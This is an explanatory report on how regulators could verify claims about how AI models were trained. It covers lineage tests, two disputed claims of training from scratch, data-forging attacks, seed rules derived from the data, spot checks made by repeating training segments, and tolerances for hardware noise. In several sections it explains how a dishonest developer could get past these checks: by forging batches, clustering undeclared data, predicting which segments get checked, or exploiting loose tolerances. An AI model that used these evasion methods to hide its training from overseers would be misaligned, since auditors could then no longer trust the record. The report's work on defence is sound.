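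Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share the design of Meta's smaller Llama models. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. To check for false alarms, they also trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same data, with different random starts and data orders. The tests found no relationship at any of four points up to 18 billion tokens. This also gives some support to the argument about seeds, since the two runs showed no sign of ending in the same place.

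The basic tests assume that nobody has rearranged the weights afterwards. For Provers who might have done so, Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test, which compares two parts of each layer that must keep their units in the same order as each other for the model to work. This test has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but it gave the expected spread of results on the 141 unrelated pairs. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of 32 layer components and retrained it from scratch.

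More recent tests also have high reported accuracy. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without a mistake, taking less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) first removes a pattern that training also produces in unrelated models, then compares what remains. On small networks and GPT-2 models, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model.

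Thakur and Khoury's test also correctly treats a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, as sharing no ancestor with that model. Zhu and colleagues likewise define distilled models as independent. This is right if the question is about starting weights, but a regulator might care just as much about distillation, because it is another way to benefit from training that the transcript leaves out.

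All these tests need the suspected ancestor's weights, so they would help if a Prover had secretly started from a public model but would be much less useful if it had started from its own undisclosed model.

For this harder case, a Verifier could test whether the model was trained from the starting point that the Prover declared. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that an untrained language model given random text favours certain tokens, and that which ones it favours depends on the seed. Training changes these preferences almost completely. Their correlation with the original preferences is then only about 0.006, but this is still reliably above chance over 10,000 random inputs.

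Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens each. Comparing each trained model with its own random start gave p-values from about 0.007 down to 4 × 10^−10, while comparisons between different seeds gave p-values above 0.2. A Verifier could therefore regenerate the declared start and look for traces of it in the final model, without using intermediate checkpoints. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses the same preferences as a fingerprint when only two trained models are available, such as an early checkpoint and a late one.

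This test would usefully supplement the seed rule but can't replace it. Some of the results were only just below the 0.01 threshold, and large models train on trillions of tokens. If the Verifier finds no trace, the Prover could say that long training erased it. Lineage tests in general may also look better than they are. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Tong and colleagues warn that researchers had mostly tested earlier methods on fine-tuned models, where detection is considerably easier.

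*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test that a developer can use to check whether someone else's model derives from its own when the other model's weights are secret. The test uses the other model's outputs. It requires the original training data, and either a large amount of text from the other model or the retraining of several models. A regulator with access to the Prover's weights would have little reason to use it.

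### Two disputed claims of training from scratch

In July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between the two models. Its analysis relied especially on the distribution of the attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates different parts of a text. The Decoder says someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub.

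Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. It said that it had developed Pangu Pro MoE itself and trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, without continuing the training of another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab also said it had used other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. Sharing code is common and doesn't mean that two models share weights.

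A high correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models have one. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that models with the same architecture tend to develop similar weight structure. Tong and colleagues also tested a method whose name and description match HonestAGI's analysis, and it was wrong in two of four comparisons. It scored two models from different seeds at 0.95, above the 0.8 threshold for calling them related, and a true descendant at only 0.49. Those models were small, so the result doesn't clear Huawei, but it does weaken HonestAGI's accusation.

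In a South Korean dispute, the accused company opened its training records. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the startup Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a state project that required models trained from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found a similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a network.

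LayerNorm weights are a poor choice for this purpose. Developers usually start them at 1, so their starting values don't depend on the random seed. They also often stay positive, which makes cosine similarity, a common measure, high for almost any pair of models. The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of about 99%, even though each of the first two numbers rose above 1 in one list and fell below 1 in the other.

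Upstage held a public session the next day, where its chief executive presented training logs, checkpoints and experimental data, according to KoreaTechDesk. Digital Today reported that the company also explained that it had reused some open-source code for running the model, and that it corrected the licence notice. The dispute ended with an apology, and in August the government kept Upstage in the project as one of three remaining teams (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

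Upstage's claim was much easier to believe because it opened its records instead of only denying the accusation. But showing checkpoints to an audience is a weaker test than letting a Verifier regenerate the starting weights from their seed and repeat the first training segment. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the Korean industry has since called for a scientific verification system.

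## Can a prover choose training data that would lead to a known checkpoint?

Requiring the starting weights to come from a seed still leaves the Prover free to choose the data. A Prover that wants to hide what it trained on could look for innocent data that lead to the same weights, and report those instead. If it succeeded, a Verifier that repeated the training would get the reported checkpoints.

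This can happen because a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose the one-weight model from the earlier example starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the average of each batch. A batch of 2 and 6 moves it to 2, and so does a batch of 3 and 5.

Large models have such coincidences too. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the 8.8 billion tokens in the run described earlier could form roughly 2^(137 billion) different sequences. Even at 32 bits each, the model's weights have only about 2^(4 billion) settings. From any given start, a vast number of sequences must therefore end in exactly the same weights. Uniqueness then depends on how hard it is to find a second match, as does the security of a hash function, since many files share each hash. Nearly all of the matching sequences are gibberish, and the Prover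 needs one that could pass for real training data.

### Forged records of deleted data

Research on this problem began with privacy. Under the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to delete their data. If the company has already trained a model on that data, the strict remedy is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, preferably at a lower cost than retraining.

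A dishonest company could keep the model and change the training record, replacing each batch that contains the deleted item with one that has nearly the same gradient. Researchers call this data forging. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, describe a second use for it. If an outsider produces evidence that a model was trained on a particular item, the company can deny it with a forged record that leaves the item out.

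Thudi and colleagues, who introduced the idea, proved that forging gets easier as batches get larger. If two datasets come from the same source, the average gradients of large batches from each will be close, just as two large polls of the same population give similar results. This helps a developer hide one photograph among many similar ones, but it helps much less with hiding exploit code among novels, because code and novels don't come from the same source.

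### How close can a forgery get?

A forged batch only has to match the original closely enough for its error to pass for hardware noise. Suliman and colleagues measured both kinds of error in four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, trained on tables, images and text. They repeated single training steps ten times to find the largest error that occurs without forgery, then forged batches with the published methods and compared the errors.

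When the forger had to replace a whole batch in float32 or float16, two common number formats, its errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest error from honest training. They were still about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise format that developers often use for large language models. A Verifier who knew the normal level of noise would have caught all of these forgeries.

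Replacing one example in a batch was easier, because a single example contributes only a small part of the batch's gradient. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some forgeries had errors as small as those from honest training, and others had errors about ten times larger. Single-example replacement is more worrying for a regulator, because if forbidden material makes up 1% of the training data, a batch of 100 contains one forbidden example on average. But the forger has to replace every occurrence, and the success of these replacements varied greatly during training. They worked worst when the model's loss on the example was high, as it often is early on, because the example then had a large gradient that was hard to imitate.

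These results depend on the Verifier choosing the right tolerance. Baluta and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should be zero, because the same software, hardware and seeds should give exactly the same numbers. They showed that the published methods couldn't forge a batch without some error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that a repeat on the same type of chip could be exact if they switched off certain speed optimisations. But errors between two different types of chip reached about 10^−6 even with the optimisations off. A Verifier that set its tolerance at 10^−8, the error it had seen on its own chips, would have rejected an honest developer.

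The experiments also compare single steps, whereas a Verifier of a large model may have a checkpoint only every thousand steps. Longer gaps let more noise build up, so the Verifier must allow more error, and the forger can spread its changes over many batches. But the forger's errors build up too, and the experiments don't show whether longer gaps would help the forger overall in a large language model.

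Better methods might reduce the forger's error to nothing. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for batches of one example in fully connected networks (the simplest kind, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next) that sort examples into classes. Two different examples always give different gradients. For larger batches, they proved that infinitely many exact forgeries exist if

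d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

Here d is the number of values in each example, b is the number of examples in the batch, and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For 32 images of 784 pixels and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact forgeries exist. The condition fails whenever the layer has at least as many units as the batch has examples, and in that case the proof doesn't show whether exact forgeries exist. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, which most language models use.

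The proof also allows pixels to take any value, including negative ones. A real image has whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255, and a Verifier would reject anything else. Nobody has an efficient method for finding an exact forgery that obeys this limit, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that no such method exists. Trying every 784-pixel image is infeasible because the number of them has 1,889 digits.

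Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. They consider all the data points whose gradients are within ε of a target gradient. For smooth models that meet some technical conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If d is 100 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10^49. A forger who samples data at random will almost never find a match.

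Dixit and colleagues also infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect, but the small volume alone doesn't establish this. The genuine data point is in the same tiny set, a near-copy of it might be too, and neither would look unusual. The result also concerns random sampling, whereas a real forger would search deliberately. So the evidence suggests that wholesale forgery is very difficult with current methods, but a Verifier would be unwise to rely on this difficulty alone.

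### Making the start and the order depend on the data

To choose data that push the weights in a particular direction, a forger needs to know the weights at that point in training, whether the forger alters existing data, generates new data or rearranges genuine data. Choi and colleagues therefore want the Prover to commit to its data before it can know the weights.

Publishing a hash of the dataset before training wouldn't be enough. The Prover could train in secret, prepare its innocent data, publish their hash and only then pretend to begin. Choi and colleagues instead make the data determine the seed:

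s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

H is a public hash function, d₁ to d_a are the data points in their listed order, ∘ joins strings end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the Prover chooses. The Prover hashes each data point, joins the hashes, appends s_rand and hashes the result to get a seed. One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data.

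The example below applies the rule to a dataset of four documents, A to D, and a model with three weights. The hashes and weights are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| | Original dataset | After one comma changes in document B |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of A, B, C and D | 7f, 2c, e1, 94 | 7f, 58, e1, 94 |
| Prover's number | 5 | 5 |
| Seed | b3 | 0d |
| Starting weights | 0.013, −0.021, 0.008 | −0.004, 0.017, −0.030 |
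| Order of training | B, D, C, A | C, A, D, B |

The comma directly changes only one of the four hashes, but the seed depends on all of them, so the start and the whole order change too.

Suppose that the Prover trained on the original dataset and wants to report the altered one. If it reports its true starting weights, they won't match the seed for the altered dataset, and the Verifier can reject the transcript without repeating any training. If it reports the starting weights that the altered dataset requires, training from them won't lead to its true checkpoints. It could try to adjust the data until training did lead there, but each adjustment would change the starting weights and the data order, so training would never reach the weights for which the Prover had designed the adjustment.

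The Verifier needs only the hashes to work out the seed, so the Prover can withhold most of the data until a test requires it. The rule also prevents the Prover from choosing its validation data (examples left out of training for later comparison), because these are the last items in the shuffled order. A separate test has to confirm that training followed the order. This test can identify only which segment each data point belonged to, so the Prover must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

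The rule doesn't stop a Prover from slipping undeclared data between the declared batches, which is a failure of faithfulness.

### Where the rule could fail

The Prover's 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset. Thirteen documents can be ordered in about 6.2 billion ways, and a hundred in about 10^158, so a Prover with a large dataset has almost no chance of finding a seed that gives a particular order.

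The Prover can still influence small details of the training order, because it can see the order each seed produces without doing any training. In a run with 18 segments, about seven of the 4.3 billion seeds would put seven chosen documents all in the last segment (2^32 ÷ 18^7 ≈ 7). Picking one of these seeds would give the Prover some control over when the model sees a few documents, but the transcript would still be true, because the Prover would really train in that order. Allowing fewer seeds wouldn't help much, because the Prover can get more orders to choose from by changing a comma in the dataset. The Verifier could remove the choice by announcing its own random number after the Prover commits to the dataset, but it would have to take part before every run.

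The rule also depends on the idealised hash function mentioned earlier. Cryptographers make the same simplification when analysing many widely used protocols, so this is probably not the rule's weakest point.

Choi and colleagues also assume that nobody can construct data that would steer the model to a chosen checkpoint whatever its starting weights and whatever the order of the data. They know of no way to do this, but they don't prove that none exists. It is easy for very simple models. In the one-weight example, training on a dataset of only 5s halves the weight's distance from 5 at every step. After ten steps, the weight is less than a thousandth as far from 5 as it was at the start, and the order of the data makes no difference.

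The hidden units in ordinary neural networks are interchangeable, which gives some reason to think that no choice of training data can lead every set of initial weights to the same checkpoint. If one set of initial weights leads to checkpoint A, then the same weights with the hidden units reordered lead to a copy of A with its units reordered in the same way. As long as that copy is far from A, the data can't lead every set of initial weights to A.

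Choi and colleagues make this argument for a fixed sequence of data, but it holds however the Prover chose the sequence, as long as the starting point is still random after the data are fixed. Their seed rule is meant to guarantee this randomness. If it does, the Prover gains very little by choosing the data as well as the seed. The argument is still informal and depends on the same assumptions as before.

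### Public randomness for choosing batches

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses forging in a system for proving that a model has unlearned something. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs don't prevent forging by themselves, because the developer could still choose which examples to put in each batch. *zkUnlearner* removes this choice with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the developer didn't make them up.

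They illustrate the benefit with a dataset of 1,024 examples, one of which the developer must delete. If the developer can choose batches of 10 freely, it has about 3.3 × 10^23 to try. If the random function chooses them, it gets only 103 batches in each pass through the data. Let p be the chance that any one batch happens to work as a forgery. The chance that at least one of N batches works is then

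1 − (1 − p)^N

According to the theorem, the developer's chance of success is much smaller with 103 random batches than with a free choice among 3.3 × 10^23. If p is 10^−20, the chance falls from near certainty to about 10^−18. But the theorem puts no limit on p, and Wang and colleagues leave its size to future research. If p were 1%, the developer would still succeed 64% of the time with random batches. The theorem therefore shows that random batches help, but not that forging is unlikely.

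Random batches also don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted item. The developer will still train on the near-copy, which will have almost the same effect. Wang and colleagues propose a proof that flags examples whose gradients are too close to the deleted item's. They don't settle what to do with a flagged example, since it may belong to someone who never asked for its deletion.

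A further difficulty in checking training transcripts is that the developer holds the secret key to the random function, so it can compute its outputs before anyone else sees them. This matters less in zkUnlearner, where other people supply and commit to the data. A Prover that supplies its own data could look at the outputs first and choose data to suit them. A Verifier would therefore need proof, perhaps from a log kept by the chips, that the Prover committed to the dataset before it could know the outputs. Choi and colleagues' seed does not require such proof.

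The system is also far from the scale of a language model. Wang and colleagues tested it on a linear model with four inputs and a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Proving a single training step of the neural network on 50 examples took less than a second.

### Working backwards from the checkpoints to the data

In a different approach by Chang and colleagues, the Verifier receives the checkpoints and the training program but never sees the training data. It tries to construct synthetic data that would explain the checkpoints. If the checkpoints came from honest training, the synthetic data should resemble the kind of data the Prover claims to have used.

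The Verifier picks a random stretch of the reported training and trains from the stretch's first checkpoint on synthetic images. It measures how far the result is from the stretch's last reported checkpoint and adjusts the images to reduce the distance. It does this 300 times on different stretches, then trains three new models on the synthetic images and tests them on real ones. If the new models do well, the synthetic images must contain some of the information in real data. When several parties claim the same model, the Verifier accepts the claim of the party whose checkpoints lead to the highest average accuracy in this test.

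Chang and colleagues tested this on two standard small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They used a three-layer network and two larger ones, ResNet18 and ResNet34, and compared each honest record with seven forged ones. The table gives the honest record's accuracy divided by that of the most successful forgery, for different numbers of synthetic images, so a figure below 1 means the forgery was more accurate.

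| Images and model | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | failed to run properly | 0.94 | 1.09 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | not tested | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | not tested | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | not tested | failed to run properly | 1.26 | 1.41 |

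The honest record beat the forgeries in all six settings when the Verifier used the largest number of synthetic images, but sometimes only narrowly. (For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the paper elsewhere gives 1.16 instead of 1.30.) With too few images, the Verifier would often have believed the thief. The forgery that usually came closest was the one most like honest training, which used a program with the stolen model built into it. The margin tended to grow with larger models and harder data, which is encouraging, but all the models tested are tiny by current standards. Most methods for making such synthetic data are for images, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that language models would be harder and more expensive to check.

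The method would probably fail against a Prover who knows the true history. It is designed to catch a thief who saves money by inventing checkpoints or tampering with the program. A developer hiding part of its data has real checkpoints that were trained on realistic data, so the Verifier would recover realistic data from them.

The method might expose a Prover that had trained mostly on a different kind of data than it declared, but Chang and colleagues didn't test this. A smaller omission could easily go unnoticed. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 500 synthetic images stand in for a training set of 50,000, so they may not reflect a hidden 1% of the data at all. The method also ranks competing claims, whereas a regulator usually has one transcript and needs to know whether to accept it, and the ratios in the table don't provide a threshold for that decision.

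### Data that don't exist when training starts

In reinforcement learning, the seed can't be derived from the dataset, because the model's attempts at each step depend on its current weights. The seed rule is supposed to prevent data from depending on the weights. A Prover can explain an odd-looking batch by saying that the model produced it. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, to online learning (where new data keep arriving during training) or to training several models together.

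They do offer a partial solution when the data arrive in large blocks. The Prover trains on one block before it sees the next, and derives a new seed from each block. The seed sets the order of the data within that block, so the Prover can't arrange them as it likes. Training continues from the existing weights with each new block.

Fixing the data one block at a time is weaker than fixing everything at the start, because the Prover knows the current weights by the time the second block arrives and could choose the block to suit them. The argument about interchangeable units doesn't apply here, because it requires a random start. Only the order remains unpredictable, so each block has to be large enough that the Prover can't find a convenient order by trying seeds. Twelve documents have only about 479 million orders, fewer than the 4.3 billion seeds, so a Prover could probably get any order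 it wanted. And if the whole block fits into one batch, the order makes no difference to the average gradient.

In reinforcement learning, a Prover could instead commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the seed for generating attempts. The Verifier could then regenerate some of the attempts from a saved checkpoint. This would make it much harder for the Prover to invent data. However, hardware noise can change a single token, and everything the model writes after it may then be different. The Verifier also couldn't regenerate scores that came from people, or from websites that have since changed.

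## Can a verifier catch a fake by repeating part of the training?

Rules about the starting weights and the data order don't stop a Prover from lying about what happened between two checkpoints. It may have trained on data it never declared, skipped data it did declare, or made up some of the checkpoints. The most direct check is to repeat some of the training and compare the result with the corresponding checkpoint in the transcript.

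Proof-of-Learning relies on repeating parts of the training, and Choi and colleagues use this as the final test of any suspicious segment. But repeating a segment takes as much computing as training it did the first time, so a Verifier can repeat only a few. The result also rarely matches the original exactly, so the Verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### Repeating one segment

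A check of one segment goes as follows.

1. The Prover publishes hashes of its checkpoints, batches and settings before it knows which segments the Verifier will choose.
2. The Verifier picks a segment. The Prover hands over the checkpoints at its start and end and the batches in between, and the Verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The Verifier loads the first checkpoint, including the running memory of past gradients if the training method keeps one.
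4. It trains on the reported batches, in the reported order, with the reported settings and seed.
5. It measures how far its own weights are from the second checkpoint. This distance is the reproduction error, and the segment passes if it is small enough.

Because the Verifier can repeat any segment without the others, several machines can check different segments at the same time.

Each segment must also start from the exact checkpoint where the previous one ended. The first must start from the weights that the seed produces, and the last must end at the model in question. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking scientists' training runs, and acknowledges that the system doesn't yet enforce these requirements. A Prover could therefore pass the check with segments from one run and then submit the model from another. Comparing checkpoint hashes would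 prevent this with almost no extra computation.

A reproduction error of 0.5 would be tiny for a segment that moved the weights by 100 and enormous for one that moved them by 0.6. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the error by the average distance that the weights moved:

error = |Ŵ_i − W_i| ÷ ½( |Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)| + |W_i − W_(i−1)| )

W_(i−1) and W_i are the reported checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ_i is the Verifier's own result. The bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. Suppose the Verifier's training moves the weights by 10, the reported end checkpoint is 10.4 from the start, and the two end points are 0.51 apart. The average of 10 and 10.4 is 10.2, so the error is 0.51 ÷ 10.2, or 0.05.

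This number is at most 2, because the distance between the two end points can't exceed the sum of their distances from the start. Two equally long movements in unrelated directions would give about 1.4, since random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles. Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if the error stays below a limit ε with probability above 1 − δ, allowing for hardware noise.

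### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that a share s of the segments is false, that any false segment would fail if the Verifier repeated it, and that the Verifier picks k segments at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
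| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

The length of the transcript hardly matters. If 5% of the segments are false, 59 checks will find one with probability 95%, whether there are 2,000 segments or 2 million. This is good news for anyone checking a long training run. (In a short transcript the odds are somewhat better than the formula gives, because the Verifier won't pick the same segment twice.)

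False claims that affect few segments are much harder to find. If one segment in 1,000 is false, 59 checks find it about 6% of the time, and a Verifier would have to repeat 950 segments to be 95% sure of finding it. By the earlier calculation for a covert adversary, a 6% chance of being caught deters cheating only if the penalty is at least about 16 times the gain from cheating.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In some of their runs, the Prover had stopped training early and made up the rest of the record. The Verifier repeated ten segments of 50 steps each. According to the formula, at most 35% of runs should pass if a tenth of the record is false, 3% if three-tenths is, and 0.1% if half is. The measured pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks would catch 95% of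 the runs in which a tenth of the record was false.

The same check caught every run in which the Prover had tampered with the gradients or corrupted some of the training labels throughout, because every segment of those runs was false. *SciCheck* also examines statistics that the Prover reports about each training step, such as the size of the gradient. On invented records, detectors using these statistics did little better than guessing. They ranked an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

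The formula holds only if the Prover can't tell which segments the Verifier will check. Nguyen and colleagues note a weakness in their own design, where the Verifier announces its choices after each pass through the data. Once the Verifier has announced all ten, the Prover knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the Prover can't predict future choices from past ones. The simplest solution is for the Verifier to choose segments only after the Prover has committed to the whole transcript.

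A Prover with a fixed amount of undeclared data can also change its odds of being caught by choosing where in the run to put the data. If the data are all in a few segments, random checks will probably miss them. If they are spread thinly through the whole run, every check lands on a false segment, but each segment is only slightly wrong and may be within the tolerance. The Verifier therefore needs enough checks to catch the first case and a tight enough tolerance to catch the second.

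### Should the Verifier choose the biggest changes?

Jia and colleagues proposed a rule that takes less computation than choosing updates at random. In each pass through the data, the Verifier ranks the updates by how far they moved the weights and repeats the largest few. Honest updates tend to be small, but a forger who skips some of the work is likely to leave a large one somewhere.

One test of this method used a transcript that joined two unrelated runs. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, and much larger than any genuine update. Repeating only the largest update in each pass would have found the join. Repeating one randomly chosen update per pass would have found it with probability 1/390, because each pass contained 390 updates.

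A Prover that knows the rule can predict which updates the Verifier will repeat. Jia and colleagues noticed this and suggested checking more updates, adding some random ones, or testing the model's performance at intervals. Researchers have since published several ways to get a false transcript past the original scheme with far less computation than training takes. Some exploit how the scheme chooses updates, and others exploit its tolerance.

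Fang and colleagues object more generally that checking a subset of updates is as good as checking all of them only if the subset is representative. They call a subset representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the run does. Nobody knows how to find a representative subset smaller than the whole transcript. Fang and colleagues argue that a rule that ranks each update separately is unlikely to work, because the Verifier has to be able to infer something about the other updates from the validity of one.

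Random checks don't meet this definition either. If 59 randomly chosen segments pass and the tolerance is tight enough, the Verifier has shown only that a transcript with 5% or more false segments would probably have failed. That may be enough for a regulator to enforce a compute threshold, but it doesn't rule out a forbidden dataset that fits into a single segment.

A sensible Verifier would therefore choose most segments at random, then add a few with the largest changes and any that look odd in less compute-intensive tests, which run the checkpoints without training them. The random checks protect it against a Prover that knows how the other segments are chosen.

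A Verifier that repeats only a few updates can still see much of the dataset if training makes many passes over it. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the share it sees. In their setting, with 200 passes of 390 updates each, repeating one update per pass (0.26% of the training) would show the Verifier about 40% of the dataset. If training goes through the data only once, the share of the data the Verifier sees is no larger than the share of training it repeats.

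### Why repeated training gives different weights

Computers round numbers after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last digit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain why the order of addition varies in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads running at once. Different types of GPU have different numbers of processing units, so they split the work differently. The time to fetch numbers from memory also varies, which can change which parts of a sum are ready first.

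In one experiment, the image classifier ResNet-50 was trained on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and settings designed to make results repeatable. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the three types produced three different models, with accuracies between 89.9% and 90.7%.

These differences build up over a run. In 2021, Jia and colleagues measured the buildup by repeating the training of ResNet-20 from the same starting point with the same batches. They divided the largest distance between the repeat and the original by the distance between two independently trained models, so a score of 1 would mean that the repeat was no closer to the original than an unrelated model.

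| What Jia and colleagues repeated | Error relative to two independently trained models |
|---|---|
| Single training steps | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, using deterministic operations | 0.569 |

Deterministic operations are versions of the standard calculations that always add numbers in the same order. In this experiment they slowed training, reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and still left a large error. They didn't help at all with the larger ResNet-50. Later work produced exact matches on one type of GPU, which suggests that the 2021 figures no longer reflect what careful software can do. Those figures still show why a verifier should compare short segments instead of whole runs.

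The segments don't have to be very short. With a checkpoint after every pass through the data (390 steps), the error for ResNet-20 was still lower than for the whole run with deterministic operations. Many developers already save checkpoints this often.

### Setting the tolerance

If the tolerance is too tight, honest Provers fail because of hardware noise, and if it is too loose, false segments pass. Jia and colleagues would set it between the largest error from honest repeats and the distance between two independently trained models.

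The upper end of this range makes sense for catching a thief, who has to connect a stolen model to an unrelated run, but it is far too loose for a regulator. A Prover that left 5% of its data out of the record has real checkpoints, and an honest repeat of the declared training might end quite close to them. The Verifier should therefore keep the tolerance as near as possible to the noise level of an honest repeat.

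To catch a fake by repeating part of the training, a verifier has to know how much an honest repeat can differ from the original. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains a model of its own, repeats some segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest difference it sees. For an image classifier whose calculations don't repeat exactly, the tolerance was 0.05 in some runs and 0.84 in others, on a scale where a segment with no training scores 1.

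A loose tolerance let one false record through. The Verifier happened to pick the segment in which the Prover had stopped training, so only the first 35 of its 50 steps were real. The error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65, and the segment passed. The other 21 invented records that passed in this group did so because none of the ten checks landed on a false segment.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing and the Verifier checks 59 of them, about 45% of honest transcripts will fail at least once. To bring this down to 5%, each honest segment's chance of failing has to be less than 0.1%. Repeating a failed segment several times helps only partly, because the Verifier's noise differs each time but the noise from the Prover's run is fixed in the reported checkpoint.

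Fang and colleagues prove, under some mathematical conditions, that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest results, say 99%. Given an assumption about what false results look like, each step also has a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a chosen share of them. If the first number is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both targets. Nobody can yet calculate either number for a real network, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training.

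Their practical suggestion is to stop using one fixed tolerance for the whole run. Suppose that the tolerance is always 0.5. For a segment that moves the weights by 10, this allows an error of 5%. For a segment that moves them by only 0.4, the error allowed is larger than the whole movement, so the comparison tells the Verifier almost nothing. Fang and colleagues would instead set

tolerance = α × min( |g|, |g′| )

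Here g is the change in the weights that the Prover reports, g′ is the change that the Verifier gets, and α is a constant. This also limits the angle between the two changes to less than 60 degrees when α = 1, and to less than about 6 degrees when α = 0.1. The reasoning is that honest training succeeds in spite of the noise, so the noise can't often push the weights in a completely different direction.

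With α = 1, this limit stopped every attack on the scheme that Fang and colleagues knew of, including their own. Choi and colleagues' error measure divides by the distance moved, which has much the same effect as a tolerance that grows with that distance.

Neither version comes with a proof. Fang and colleagues leave open how to construct the best tolerance and whether a forger could get past even the best one.

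### Making the two runs match exactly

If the Verifier could reproduce the Prover's weights exactly, it could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact reproduction across different types of GPU.

The method does each calculation with more digits than the finished model needs, then rounds the result. Hardware noise affects only the last few digits, so rounding usually removes it. Rounding can fail when a number is close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 and 3. The Prover therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the Verifier rounds them the same way.

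The Verifier must not copy every rounding direction. Suppose the Prover gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2. If the Verifier gets 1.9999 and copies that direction, it ends up with 1. The log therefore records a direction only for numbers far enough from the nearest rounded value.

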